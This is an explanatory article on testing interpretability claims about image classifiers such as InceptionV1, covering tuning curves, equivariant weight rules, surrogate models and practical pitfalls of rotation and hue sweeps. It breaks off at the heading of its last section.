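# Testing Explanations of Vision Networks by Rotating and Recoloring Their Inputs

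## Units, tuning curves and surrogates

Rotation and color sweeps test explanations of neural networks that process images. A researcher starts from a claim about what one small part of a network does, works out how that part should respond when the image turns or its colors shift, then transforms the image step by step and records the response. For example, if a part detects curves that face up, like the bottom of a bowl, it should respond strongly to a picture of a bowl. The response should weaken when the picture is turned by 20 degrees and fall to zero at 90. If the network has similar parts for other orientations, one of them should respond more strongly as the first responds less. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported this pattern among the curve detectors of InceptionV1, an image classifier.

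A unit that detected bowls in any orientation would have kept responding as the picture rotated. The photographs that activate it most might still look much like the curve detector's, because bowls in photographs are mostly upright. Rotating the picture distinguishes the two explanations even if these photographs look alike.

### Units and layers

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns one grid of numbers into another. It contains a set of filters, each a small block of weights, which are numbers that training has set. The layer slides each filter across the grid. At every stop it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. A function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one alone.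 The number that comes out is an activation, or response:

response at position p = ReLU(bias + sum of weight × earlier activation, over the patch around p)

Suppose a unit receives activations of 2, 0 and 5, with weights of 1, −3 and 0.5 and a bias of zero. The weighted sum is 4.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the second activation rises from 0 to 2, the sum drops to −1.5 and ReLU outputs zero. Negative weights therefore let one detector switch another off. Olah and colleagues found that a curve detector in InceptionV1 has positive weights from earlier detectors of similarly oriented curves, laid out along the arc, and negative weights from detectors of curves facing the opposite way. This kind of account describes a mechanism, which is the computation that produces a response through weights and nonlinearities such as ReLU.

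A unit is one channel of a layer, which consists of one filter's outputs at every position where it is applied. Much of the literature calls this a "neuron". The filter has the same weights at every position, so a curve in the top left corner of an image and a curve in the middle can both excite the same unit, at different places on its grid of outputs. The unit's response at each position is a single number, so a measurement of that response has to specify a position as well as an image.

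*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet. The network sorts photographs of 224 by 224 pixels into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet competition, where it set the state of the art that year. It has 22 layers with weights, and a ReLU follows every convolution. It is small and old by current standards. Its first five layers hold only 1,056 units, few enough for people to examine one by one, and a group centered on OpenAI did so around 2020 in a series of articles called Circuits.

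| Layer | Grid of positions | Units | Some features that researchers have reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 | edges, contrasts between two colors |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | edges, with less regard to exact position |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 | lines, very small curves |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | curves, small circles, changes from fine to coarse texture |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | larger curves, object boundaries, parted fur |

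The "mixed" layers run filters of several sizes side by side and stack the results. In mixed3b, 128 units come from 1×1 filters, 192 from 3×3, 96 from 5×5 and 64 from a branch that first pools neighboring values. One step on the 28 by 28 grid corresponds to eight pixels of the image. A much larger area of the image can affect a single response. For example, the curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels.

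### Tuning curves, invariance and equivariance

A tuning curve plots a unit's response against one property of the input, such as angle or hue. The images used to measure it form a transformation sweep, a series that varies only one or two controlled properties. In an idealized tuning curve for the upward-curve unit, the response might be 10 at zero degrees, 7 at 18, 2 at 36 and zero from 54 onward, with the same fall on the other side. A researcher can make the sweep by rotating a photograph, or by drawing a new curve at each angle with a program. Such a drawing is a synthetic stimulus, and the researcher knows its properties exactly.

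An input's orbit is the set of all its transformed versions. Under rotation, the orbit of the bowl picture is a closed loop of images, one for each angle, and rotating the picture in steps of 18 degrees gives twenty of them. Hue rotation shifts every color in an image by the same angle around the color wheel, so its orbit also closes after 360 degrees.

Two patterns of response matter most. Write x for the image, g for a transformation of it and f for the response. The response is invariant if

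f(gx) = f(x),

that is, if transforming the image leaves it unchanged. InceptionV1 has a unit for dog heads that responds to heads facing left and to heads facing right, so a mirror flip should make little difference to it. An invariant unit has a flat tuning curve. A unit that never responds to anything also has one, so the line must lie above zero to count for much.

Equivariance is the richer case:

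f(gx) = g f(x).

Transforming the image changes the responses, but in a fixed and predictable way. The letter g does two jobs here, since on the left it acts on an image and on the right on a set of responses. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, spell this out for two cases. If g shifts the image sideways, then g also shifts each unit's grid of responses sideways, at least if one ignores pooling and filters that skip positions. If g rotates the image around one point, f is the list of responses that the ten curve detectors of mixed3b give at that point, and g moves each entry to a neighboring place in the list. With the idealized numbers above and ten evenly spaced detectors, an upright curve gives

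(10, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2)

and the same curve turned by 36 degrees gives

(2, 10, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The numbers are the same, but each now belongs to the next unit. The same can happen with color. InceptionV1 has units that respond to one hue in the middle of a patch and the opposite hue around it, and different units prefer different hues. A hue rotation should shift activity from one of these units to another.

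Shifts differ greatly from the other two transformations because convolution builds the response to them into the network, which applies the same filter at every position. The design of InceptionV1 does not tie one curve detector to the next. Training happened to produce rotated copies, and they need not be exact. Olah and colleagues note that some families have a member missing, and that one unit's wiring may differ slightly from its siblings'. Line detectors repeat after 180 degrees and some texture detectors after 90, because a line or a hatched pattern looks the same after such a turn. Rotational equivariance in this network is therefore an empirical claim about particular units that a sweep can disprove.

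The method comes from visual neuroscience, where experimenters record from single cells in an animal's visual system while showing it bars and shapes at different angles. Olah and colleagues count tuning curves and synthetic stimuli among that field's classic methods. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) points out that scientists had already discovered curve-detecting cells in the animal visual cortex. Convolutional networks are easier to study in at least one way, because a network has one unit and one set of weights for each detector, whereas a brain has separate copies, perhaps tens of thousands, for different places in the visual field.

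### When one unit is not one feature

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Features often share units, although so far each has had its own. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no shared visual trait that would explain this. Such a unit is called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many units. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, one active feature looks like faint activity in others, but this interference is low if few features are present at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022),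 in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in very small networks. A network with two dimensions for five features kept only the two most important when the features often occurred together, but stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, when they were rare. It is less certain how far this applies to large networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still call superposition a hypothesis in the case of large language models, and they cite work in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own.

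This makes sweeps harder to interpret, because rotating a set of cat pictures might give a sensible tuning curve for unit 55 without showing that it also responds to cars. Elhage and colleagues list curve detectors among the cases where a feature matches a single unit, so early InceptionV1 is a good place to start. But Gorton (2024) found that some units there have no evident meaning of their own and help represent features that do make sense.

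### Models that stand in for the network

Gorton's tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Let h be the list of activations at one position. The SAE computes

z = ReLU(W_in h + b), and then ĥ = W_out z.

Each entry of z gives the strength of one dictionary direction, the columns of W_out are the directions themselves, and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild h. In the standard version, training minimizes

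‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction and the second, with weight λ, pushes most of z to zero. For the 480 units of mixed3b, a dictionary eight times as wide would have 3,840 entries, of which only a few should be active at any position. The hope is that each entry stands for one feature even where the units do not. An entry of z is a single number at a single position, just as a unit's response is, so a researcher can take its tuning curve in the same way.

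A transcoder has nearly the same form but a different target. It reads a layer's input and predicts the layer's output:

z = ReLU(W_in h_in + b), and then ĥ_out = W_out z + c,

where c is a second constant. An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, while a transcoder replaces the step that produced them. Both are surrogates, simpler models built to stand in for part or all of a network so that people can understand it. A surrogate need not come from training, either. Olah and colleagues describe a version of the curve detectors with every weight set by hand.

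In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) argues that researchers underrated how much changed when they moved from modeling representations to modeling computations. If an SAE's dictionary entries are understandable and add up to the activations, he considers them one valid description of what the activations contain, even if they make the network's later steps look complicated. A transcoder also implies a claim about how the network computes its output from its input, and that claim can be false even when all the transcoder's predictions on familiar data are good. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, which can return the same ordered list after quite different steps. A transcoder is more constrained than this comparison suggests, because it replaces one layer at a time and has to match the true activations after each. Two sorting programs whose memory had to match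 after every step would probably be the same program. Even so, Olah built a small example in which a transcoder learned a mechanism that the original model did not have.

Response fidelity is agreement between surrogate and original in their responses, and mechanistic faithfulness is agreement in how they compute those responses. A surrogate can have the first without the second, as the dog-head unit shows. According to Olah and colleagues, InceptionV1 handles left-facing and right-facing heads in two pathways that inhibit each other, and joins them only at the end. They note that it could have used a much cruder method, responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, wherever the pieces lie. A surrogate that worked this way could match the original on every ordinary photograph of a dog and every mirror image, giving it high response fidelity on those images without mechanistic faithfulness.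 A picture with the snout moved to the back of the head should reveal the difference, because the jumble detector would respond as before and the original should not.

Researchers can test whether an explanation predicts a given unit's response to rotated or recolored images by running the sweep. It is harder to determine whether a surrogate's correct prediction shows that it uses the network's own mechanism. Barez and colleagues list this question, proxy fidelity, among the field's open problems. Their concern applies to mechanisms found only in the surrogate as well as those found only in the network.

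## How a claimed mechanism predicts the response to a transformed image

An explanation that names a unit's inputs and the weights on them already implies a prediction for the rotated image. One works out how the inputs change when the image turns, then puts the new values through the old weights. For a family of units there is a shortcut, because the weights tend to repeat from one member to the next. Olah and colleagues state the rule in one line:

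W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

Here a is a unit in an earlier layer, b is a unit in a later one, and W(a → b) is the weight between them. T replaces a unit with its transformed counterpart, for instance the curve detector at 0 degrees with the one at 90. Under this rule, the weight depends only on the relative orientation of a and b. Convolution guarantees the rule for shifts, but InceptionV1 follows it only approximately for rotations.

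### From weights to responses

Each weight in a filter also has a place. A filter for the bottom of a bowl might take the earlier upward-curve unit at three positions in a horizontal row, since the curve runs sideways there. The filter for the same curve turned by 90 degrees has to take the turned unit in a vertical column. If p is an offset from the filter's center and Rp is that offset after the rotation, the full condition is

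W(Ta → Tb, Rp) = W(a → b, p).

*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) gives the kernel constraint for mirror images, which requires flipping every filter to have the same effect as reordering the layer's input and output channels.

Now write a(p; x) for the response of unit a at offset p to image x, and suppose that the earlier layer is already equivariant, so that Ta(Rp; Rx) = a(p; x). The weighted sum that reaches unit Tb from the rotated image is then

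sum of W(Ta → Tb, Rp) × Ta(Rp; Rx) = sum of W(a → b, p) × a(p; x).

The right-hand side is the sum that reached b from the original image. (The sums run over all units and offsets, so listing them in rotated order leaves nothing out.) If b and Tb have the same bias, ReLU turns equal sums into equal responses:

Tb(Rx) = b(x).

Rotating the image therefore permutes the later units, which can serve as equivariant inputs to the next layer. The first layer only needs filters that are rotated copies of each other, because its inputs are the red, green and blue pixel values, which have no orientation. The result holds at the center of rotation and is exact only for quarter turns, since a pixel grid does not map onto itself at other angles.

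Ignoring the spatial part makes the predicted numbers badly wrong. Suppose the filter for the upward curve has a weight of 1/3 at each of three positions in a row, and the response at each position is 10, for a total of 10. After a quarter turn, the three strong responses lie in a column. A unit that uses the correct earlier detector but keeps its weights along the old row includes only the middle response, so its total is about 3.3 instead of 10.

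The argument still holds with ReLU because ReLU acts on each unit separately, so units can swap places before or after it with the same result. Bökman and Kahl prove that this is true only of permutations, possibly combined with positive rescaling. It is therefore not true of a change of sign. A Sobel filter compares the brightness on its left with that on its right, so giving the image a half turn changes an output of 10 to −10. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, ran all 65,536 two-tone images of 4 by 4 pixels through such a filter. The coarsened outputs before and after a half turn determined each other completely, while those before and after a quarter turn did not. If a ReLU follows the filter, the −10 becomes zero, and the network needs another unit with the opposite weights to respond to the turned image. InceptionV1 has such units. According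 to Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, its Gabor filters, striped patterns that respond to edges, almost always come in pairs in which one is the negative of the other.

Allowing for rescaling matters because differences in response strength can cancel out. If one curve detector responds twice as strongly as another in the same family, but the next layer gives it half the weight, the rest of the network is unaffected. A difference in height between two tuning curves is therefore weaker evidence against a mechanism than a peak at the wrong angle.

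So far, we have inferred a network's responses from its weights. The reverse inference needs extra assumptions. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of it for networks whose function essentially determines their weights, but whether deep ReLU networks meet that condition is still open.

### Four units and one extra weight

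The curve circuit makes a good example if one cuts it down to four early units and four later ones, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and ignores spatial layout. A curve at 0 degrees produces early responses of (10, 4, 0, 4). Each later unit adds the early response at its own orientation, subtracts the one at the opposite orientation, and applies ReLU:

- 0 degrees: 10 − 0 = 10
- 90 degrees: 4 − 4 = 0
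- 180 degrees: 0 − 10 = −10, which becomes 0
- 270 degrees: 4 − 4 = 0

Turning the curve by 90 degrees moves the early responses along by one place, to (4, 10, 4, 0). The same subtractions now give 0, 10, 0 and 0, so the later response has moved along by one place too.

The pattern breaks if we add a weight of 0.5 from the early 0-degree unit to the later 90-degree unit, with no matching weight for any other later unit. At a curve angle of 0, the later 90-degree unit's sum is then 4 − 4 + 5 = 5, whereas in the symmetric circuit it is zero.

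| Angle of the curve | Early units | Later units, symmetric weights | Later 90-degree unit with the extra input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10, 4, 0, 4 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |
| 90° | 4, 10, 4, 0 | 0, 10, 0, 0 | 12 |
| 180° | 0, 4, 10, 4 | 0, 0, 10, 0 | 0 |
| 270° | 4, 0, 4, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0 |

The last column is the altered unit's tuning curve. Its main peak, at 90 degrees, is now 12 instead of 10, and it has a second bump at 0. A finer sweep could show two separate peaks or one, depending on the early units. If their responses drop from 10 to 4 within the first 30 degrees and then level off, the curve dips between the two peaks. If their responses fall off smoothly, the bumps merge into one lopsided bump that peaks closer to 75 degrees than to 90. In both cases, someone who knows about the extra weight can predict the distortion, which someone who assumes the family is perfectly symmetric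 would miss.

The example also separates two predictions. Any set of weights that obeys the symmetry rule makes the activity shift when the curve turns. If the later units merely copied the early ones, their responses would be (10, 4, 0, 4) and would shift in the same way. The subtraction removes the two 4s, which narrows the tuning curve. The shift therefore tests whether the weights obey the symmetry rule, while the width of the tuning curve gives evidence about their values.

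### Circuits that create orientation

Olah and colleagues sort circuits by what happens to the symmetry between one layer and the next. In the simplest kind, the inputs are invariant and the outputs are equivariant. Rotation maps each input unit to itself, so Ta = a and the condition becomes W(a → Tb, Rp) = W(a → b, p). The weights from a to Tb are therefore the weights from a to b with their spatial pattern rotated.

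Mixed3a has fifteen high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or blurred texture on the other, as where a sharp object meets a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* factored the weights from the previous layer, conv2d2, to test whether the detectors inherit their orientation from earlier units that already have one. It found that the same two clusters of earlier units, one for fine textures and one for coarse, feed all the detectors. Each detector has positive weights from one cluster and negative weights from the other on one side, with the signs reversed on the other side. The angle of the dividing line varies from detector to detector, so the orientation appears to come from how the weights are arranged rather than from the earlier units.

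The claimed mechanism predicts a tuning curve, which shows how a unit's response changes as the image rotates. Suppose a detector prefers fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right, and each texture contributes 5 when it is on its preferred side. In the preferred position, the sum is 5 + 5 = 10. After a quarter turn, each half of the filter contains equal amounts of both textures, so the contributions cancel. After a half turn, both textures are on the side where their weights are negative, so the sum is −10 and ReLU returns zero. Each unit should have one peak per full turn, and the family as a whole should cover all 360 degrees. The article's sweep with synthetic textures confirmed this.

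One input, unit 181 of conv2d2, does not fit the scheme. It detects contrasts between textures, so it already has a spatial structure, and one would expect detector 70 of mixed3a to use it for its orientation. That would require a positive stripe of weights down the middle, but the actual weights look like those of the fine-texture cluster. Unit 181 may serve only as a fine-texture detector here, but if its response varies with angle, it could still add a small irregularity to unit 70's tuning curve.

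The same reasoning applies to mirror images. In the middle layers, rotated copies of units become rarer and flipped pairs become more common. One such pair responds to a person beside an animal. Each unit has positive weights from human detectors on its human side and negative weights from them on its animal side, and the signs are reversed for dog detectors. If a photograph of a person to the left of a dog excites one unit, the flipped photograph should excite the other.

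### Circuits that remove it

A circuit can also use the same pattern in reverse, combining rotated inputs into an output that stays the same. For example, a color center-surround unit combines contrast detectors that respond to green on one side and purple on the other, arranged around a point so that every green side faces inward. This requires W(Ta → b, Rp) = W(a → b, p). Rotating the image moves activity from one contrast detector to the next, but all the detectors feed the same unit with equivalent weights, so the unit's tuning curve should be flat.

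How flat the response is across angles depends on whether the family of inputs is complete. If a unit gives equal weight to the four early curve responses in the example, the total is 18 at each of the four angles. Without the early 270-degree unit, the totals at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees are 14, 18, 14 and 8, with the lowest at the missing unit's orientation.

Circle detectors combine curves that bend around a common center, while units called evolutes combine curves that face away from it. Both should respond equally at every angle when the image rotates around the center of the filter. A complete circle can't test this, because it looks the same at every angle and almost any unit would respond to it steadily. A single arc is a better test, and the prediction depends on the point it rotates around. If the arc travels around the filter's center, it excites one curve detector after another,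 and the circle unit's response should hold steady. If it instead turns 180 degrees around its own midpoint, it stays in place but faces outward, so the circle unit's response should drop steeply and an evolute's should rise.

Olah and colleagues describe a similar pair in an earlier layer. A small-circle unit responds to edges perpendicular to lines from the center, while a diverging-line unit responds to edges parallel to them. Both units are invariant to rotation, so rotating the whole image cannot distinguish them. Turning each short edge by 90 degrees in place should switch activity from one unit to the other.

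Some circuits build oriented units and then combine them into units that no longer depend on orientation. One layer combines a general color signal with a black-and-white signal to form oriented units with color on one side only. A later layer arranges these into units that detect black and white in the center with color around it, or the reverse. As the image rotates, the explanation predicts a moving peak in the responses of the oriented units and a flat response from the final unit. A sweep that recorded only the final unit would leave the first prediction untested.

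### Hue, and symmetry in both layers

Hue needs its own starting point at the pixels. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, treat a hue shift as a rotation H of each pixel's three color values around the gray diagonal, the line on which red, green and blue are equal. If f is the pixel and w is the filter's three weights for it, then

(Hf) · w = f · (H⁻¹w).

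Shifting an image's hue has the same effect on a filter's response as keeping the image unchanged and shifting the filter's colors the opposite way. If first-layer filters are hue-shifted copies of each other, changing the image's hue will move activity from one copy to another. In practice this is approximate, because rotating a strong color can push it outside the range that a pixel can hold. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) identifies steps of a third of a turn as the exception, because they only exchange the red, green and blue values.

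A hue shift doesn't move anything in the image, so in later layers the condition has no spatial part and is W(Ta → Tb, p) = W(a → b, p). Olah and colleagues traced it between two layers of color center-surround units. Each later unit has a positive weight from the earlier unit of the same hue, negative weights from units of slightly different hues, and weights near zero from the rest. An idealized version has six hues 60 degrees apart, with a weight of 1 for the same hue and −0.5 for each neighbor. Responses of (10, 4, 0, 0, 0, 4) in the earlier layer then become (6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) in the later one, because the preferred unit gets 10 − 2 − 2 and its neighbors get negative values, which are set to 0. Shifting the hue by 60 degrees should move the 6 to the next unit.

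This is an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit, like the curve circuit, but here similar hues inhibit each other, whereas in the curve circuit opposite curves do. (Very different hues inhibit in earlier layers.) The researchers chose the units in both examples for their clean weights, and they note that some other color units respond to a range such as yellow to red. The prediction is therefore for selected units, and finding out how far it extends to others requires measured hue sweeps.

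### Patterns that repeat before a full turn

A line looks the same after a half turn, so two quarter turns must map a line detector b back to itself. Its filter must therefore be unchanged by a half turn once the inputs have changed places. The predicted tuning curve has two equal peaks per full turn. The second peak comes from the line's symmetry, unlike the sort of bump that the extra weight produced.

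Early edge detectors show where this repetition can come from. A simple Gabor filter that responds to light on the left and dark on the right stops responding after a half turn, and the filter with the opposite weights responds instead. Complex Gabor units in the next layer add the two responses, so they detect the edge in either orientation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* traces a similar step from mixed3a to mixed3b. Boundary detector 345 has strong positive weights from units that detect a texture change across a vertical line, whichever side has the fine texture. On the same series of rotated images, the texture detectors' responses should repeat after 360 degrees and the boundary detector's after 180. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, later found both periods among mixed3b's features, 360 degrees for curves and 180 for a line.

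Line detectors also receive input from color-contrast units. A horizontal line detector has positive weights from horizontal color boundaries of every hue and negative weights from vertical ones. Shifting the hue of a two-colored horizontal boundary should not change its contribution, while rotating the boundary by 90 degrees should switch that contribution from excitation to inhibition.

The contrast units themselves tie hue and orientation together. Call a unit (hue, orientation) if it prefers the given hue on the side that the orientation points to and the opposite hue on the other side. Adding 180 degrees to the hue exchanges the two colors. So does adding 180 degrees to the orientation. Hence

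(hue + 180, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180).

Six hues and eight orientations would make 48 combinations but only 24 different units, because changing both hue and orientation by 180 degrees gives the same unit. In a sweep over both properties, a unit that peaks at (0, 0) should peak again at (180, 180) and should be near zero when only one property has changed by 180 degrees.

An image with red on the left and cyan, its opposite, on the right cannot test this prediction, because shifting its hue by 180 degrees and rotating it by 180 degrees gives back the original image, so every unit in the network will respond as before. An image with red on the left and gray on the right is a better test. If red counts as +5, gray as 0 and cyan as −5, a unit that subtracts the right side from the left gives 5 − 0 = 5. After both transformations, the left is gray and the right is cyan, so the image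 has changed but the unit still gives 0 − (−5) = 5. A unit that looks for red next to an absence of color would respond to the first image but not the second. This alternative is plausible because, as *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* notes, many color units from mixed3a onward compare a color with no color. The equal responses are expected from units that compare opposite colors, which are more typical of earlier layers.

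### A network with the symmetry built in

The weight rule can also be built into a network's design. Group convolutional networks force weights to be equal wherever two pairs of units stand in the same relation. Olah and colleagues used this design to make a different kind of prediction. If the families in InceptionV1 are rotated copies of one template, a network forced to use such copies should learn similar templates. They trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 on ImageNet, with half of its units forced into sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half forced to be rotation-invariant.

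In mixed3b this network learned analogues of several large families: curve detectors, boundary detectors, detectors of divots (sharp curves that stick out), and detectors of fur that parts in a certain direction. The authors regard this as a successful, nontrivial prediction. That seems fair for the choice of features, since the design did not require the network to learn parted fur, but the rotated copies are not evidence because the design guaranteed them. The model's accuracy was very poor, which the authors attribute to a lack of tuning, and they matched the families by what the units appeared to detect. The experiment makes it more plausible that a curve family is one template in many orientations, but it cannot show whether any particular curve detector in InceptionV1 has the weights that the rest of its family would predict.

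### Where the symmetry breaks

The arithmetic above also predicts the effects of the imperfections that Olah and colleagues list. If a later unit is missing, activity fades at some angles because no other unit covers them. A missing early unit has a larger effect. Without the early 270-degree unit in the four-unit circuit, the later 270-degree unit loses its only positive input and never responds. The later 90-degree unit loses its inhibition, and its tuning curve widens from (0, 10, 0, 0) to (4, 10, 4, 0). One missing unit would therefore explain abnormal responses in two later units tuned to opposite angles. Some detectors that seem to be missing may instead be represented as directions across several units, since Gorton found many additional curve detectors of this kind with a sparse autoencoder.

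A unit with slightly different wiring produces distortions like the second bump. Describing units as a family is appealing because one need only understand a single member, so the description is weakest for a unit like this. Olah and colleagues concede that treating a family as exactly equivariant can leave gaps in how well we understand it.

Other families of units vary in ways that do not form a group. In a group of transformations, such as rotations, any two combine into a third and each can be undone. InceptionV1 has versions of a dog-head detector for short and long snouts, and matching units for humans and dogs, while a network trained on scenes has units that vary with camera perspective. No simple operation on pixels lengthens a snout, and repeated lengthening never restores the original. Size is an intermediate case. Similar circuits build small, medium and large circles from curves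 of matching size, but usually in different layers, so enlarging an image shifts activity between layers instead of permuting the units within one. A researcher can still compare the sizes, but the formula for a single layer does not apply.

### How common symmetric weights are

The examples so far come mostly from one network and from circuits that researchers picked out by hand. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, looked across many networks with a much coarser measure. They averaged all the filters in a layer into one small grid of weights, the mean kernel, and compared it with its rotated and mirrored versions. With K scaled to length 1 and T running over the seven ways to turn or flip a square that move something, the score is

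S(K) = 1 − ½ × average of ‖T(K) − K‖,

so a perfectly symmetric kernel scores 1. Scores were consistently high in classifiers trained on ImageNet, on the small photographs of CIFAR and on the scenes of Places365. They were lower in the first layer, and the symmetry was absent before training. It also depended on the task: a network that had learned to count heads did not have highly symmetric kernels.

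If every pair of units in a layer obeyed the weight rule, the mean kernel would be symmetric, because rotating it would only rearrange the terms of the average. A symmetric mean kernel does not imply that the units obey the rule, however, since four unrelated filters that lean left, right, up and down also average to a symmetric kernel. High scores are therefore expected if rotated families are widespread, but they do not show that any exist.

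Symmetry scores fell sharply in layers that move their filters two positions at a time. With an even image size, the filters in such a layer reach the border of added zeros only at the top and left, and the weights adapt to this. When Alsallakh and colleagues retrained a network that labels each pixel of an image with a different treatment of borders, the share of pixels with consistent labels after a mirror flip rose from 91.4% to 93.6%. Some deviations from the weight rule may therefore result from how the network handles image borders and have little to do with the features.

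Bökman and Kahl's test comes closer to testing individual units, but only for mirror flips. They flipped all the filters of a trained network, reordered the channels to match the original as well as possible, and averaged the two sets of weights. If every filter is symmetric or has a mirror-image counterpart, the averaged network should work about as well as the original. For ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, accuracy fell by 2.9 or 4.4 percentage points depending on the training recipe, compared with 20 points in earlier work that merged two separately trained copies. For a version trained to give the same output for an image and its mirror image, the drop almost disappeared.

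In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) tested rotation by measuring responses instead of weights. For each channel, they searched the layer for the one that best matched it after a quarter turn, which is a generous criterion when a layer has many channels. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, early and middle layers had far more rotated copies than invariant channels, and rotating the training digits made little difference in those layers. They also found that narrower networks learned more equivariance to shifts, whereas Alsallakh and colleagues report that drastic cuts in capacity reduced the symmetry of the mean kernel. These two results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different transformations and measures, but they are a reason to inspect a new network's weights before assuming that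 the weight rule applies to it.

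## Making and scoring a rotation or color sweep

To run a sweep, a researcher chooses an image that excites the unit and makes transformed copies of it. For each copy, the researcher finds the position on the unit's grid that still covers the same content, records the response there, and compares the resulting tuning curve with the prediction. An error at any of these steps can be mistaken for a property of the network. For example, a fine-texture unit may respond less to a photograph turned by 45 degrees because it prefers the original orientation, or because the software blurred the photograph while turning it.

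### Natural and synthetic stimuli

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) uses both natural images and drawings. A rotated photograph keeps the kinds of texture, shading and clutter found in the network's training images. But researchers can vary few of its properties. They can rotate or resize it with software, but can't easily tighten one curve without changing the rest of the image. Photographs also lack labels for the angle and radius of their curves, and clear curves are rare in them. Rotating a photograph also rotates its background and shadows, so something other than the curve may cause a change in the response.

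With drawings, a program can set each property separately. It can vary angle and curvature together to map responses in two dimensions, then change only the color or the fill. But a plain arc on an empty background looks little like the training data, which could affect the result. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) found that image classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on medical images unlike either. A predicted shift of activity that fails to appear on drawings might therefore still occur on photographs.

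Using photographs can introduce a selection effect. If a researcher searches a large dataset for the patch that excites a unit most, nearly any change to that patch will lower the response, so the response will almost certainly peak at the original angle. How fast the response falls and which other unit responds instead are more informative than the location of the peak.

### What goes wrong when an image turns

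To turn an image by an angle θ, software goes through the pixels of the new image one at a time and looks up where each came from. A pixel at (x, y), measured from the center, takes its value from the point

(x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ)

in the original. At 90 degrees this is (y, −x), which is always the position of another pixel, so the software only has to copy values. At 18 degrees, the pixel at (10, 0) takes its value from (9.51, −3.09), where there is no pixel. The usual solution is bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels.

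Averaging neighboring pixels blurs the image. If a white line one pixel wide has the value 1 and its surroundings 0, a reading halfway between the line and its neighbor gives 0.5. This hardly affects a curve with a radius of 60 pixels, but it can remove a fine texture. Because turns of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees don't blur the image, a texture unit that is invariant to rotation can still show a tuning curve with four peaks. One check is to turn the image by 18 degrees and back, which restores its orientation but not its sharpness, and see whether the response has dropped. Copying the nearest pixel avoids averaging but gives jagged edges. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, found that nearest-pixel copying affected their networks' performance, so they used bilinear interpolation. Redrawing a synthetic curve at each angle requires no interpolation.

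Aliasing is a different problem, in which patterns too fine for a grid turn into false coarse ones. A grid needs at least two samples per cycle to represent a repeating pattern. On a grid 28 positions wide, a pattern with 20 cycles gives the same values as one with 28 − 20 = 8 cycles. If the true pattern moves right, the false one moves left, 2.5 times as far. This happens inside a network when a layer keeps only every second position. ReLU also contributes, because cutting off the negative half of a smooth wave creates sharp corners, which contain fine detail. As Gruver and colleagues explain, ReLU alone causes no error when the image moves by whole pixels, since the same values appear in new places, but it does cause error for fractional movements.

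Rotating a square image also leaves empty corners, and their edges can activate edge and curve detectors. Edixhoven and colleagues set every pixel outside the largest circle that fits in the image to zero, at every angle including the original. Gruver and colleagues instead filled the gaps with a reflection of the image. The circular mask also has an edge, which nearby units may detect, so readings are safer well inside the circle.

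Even quarter turns can fail in layers that move their filters or pooling windows several positions at a time. Suppose a layer takes the maximum of each 2 by 2 block on a 5 by 5 grid. It covers the first four columns and rows and ignores the last of each. After a quarter turn, one of the ignored edges lies on a side that the layer does cover, and the blocks group different values. Edixhoven and colleagues prove that quarter turns are exact only if

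(i − k) mod s = 0,

where i is the width of the input, k the width of the filter or window, and s the stride, the number of positions it moves at each step. They tested this on a small network with rotated filter copies built in, which they trained to distinguish an image from the same image turned by 90 degrees. A rotation-invariant network cannot do this. With filters 3 pixels wide and a stride of 2, the network separated the two perfectly when the image was 32 pixels wide and could not separate them at all when it was 33.

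InceptionV1 has this problem in its first layer, where 7-pixel filters move two pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image. The resulting grid, with 112 positions per side, is half a pixel off center. This offset matters little for large curves but could matter for fine textures.

### Reading the same point

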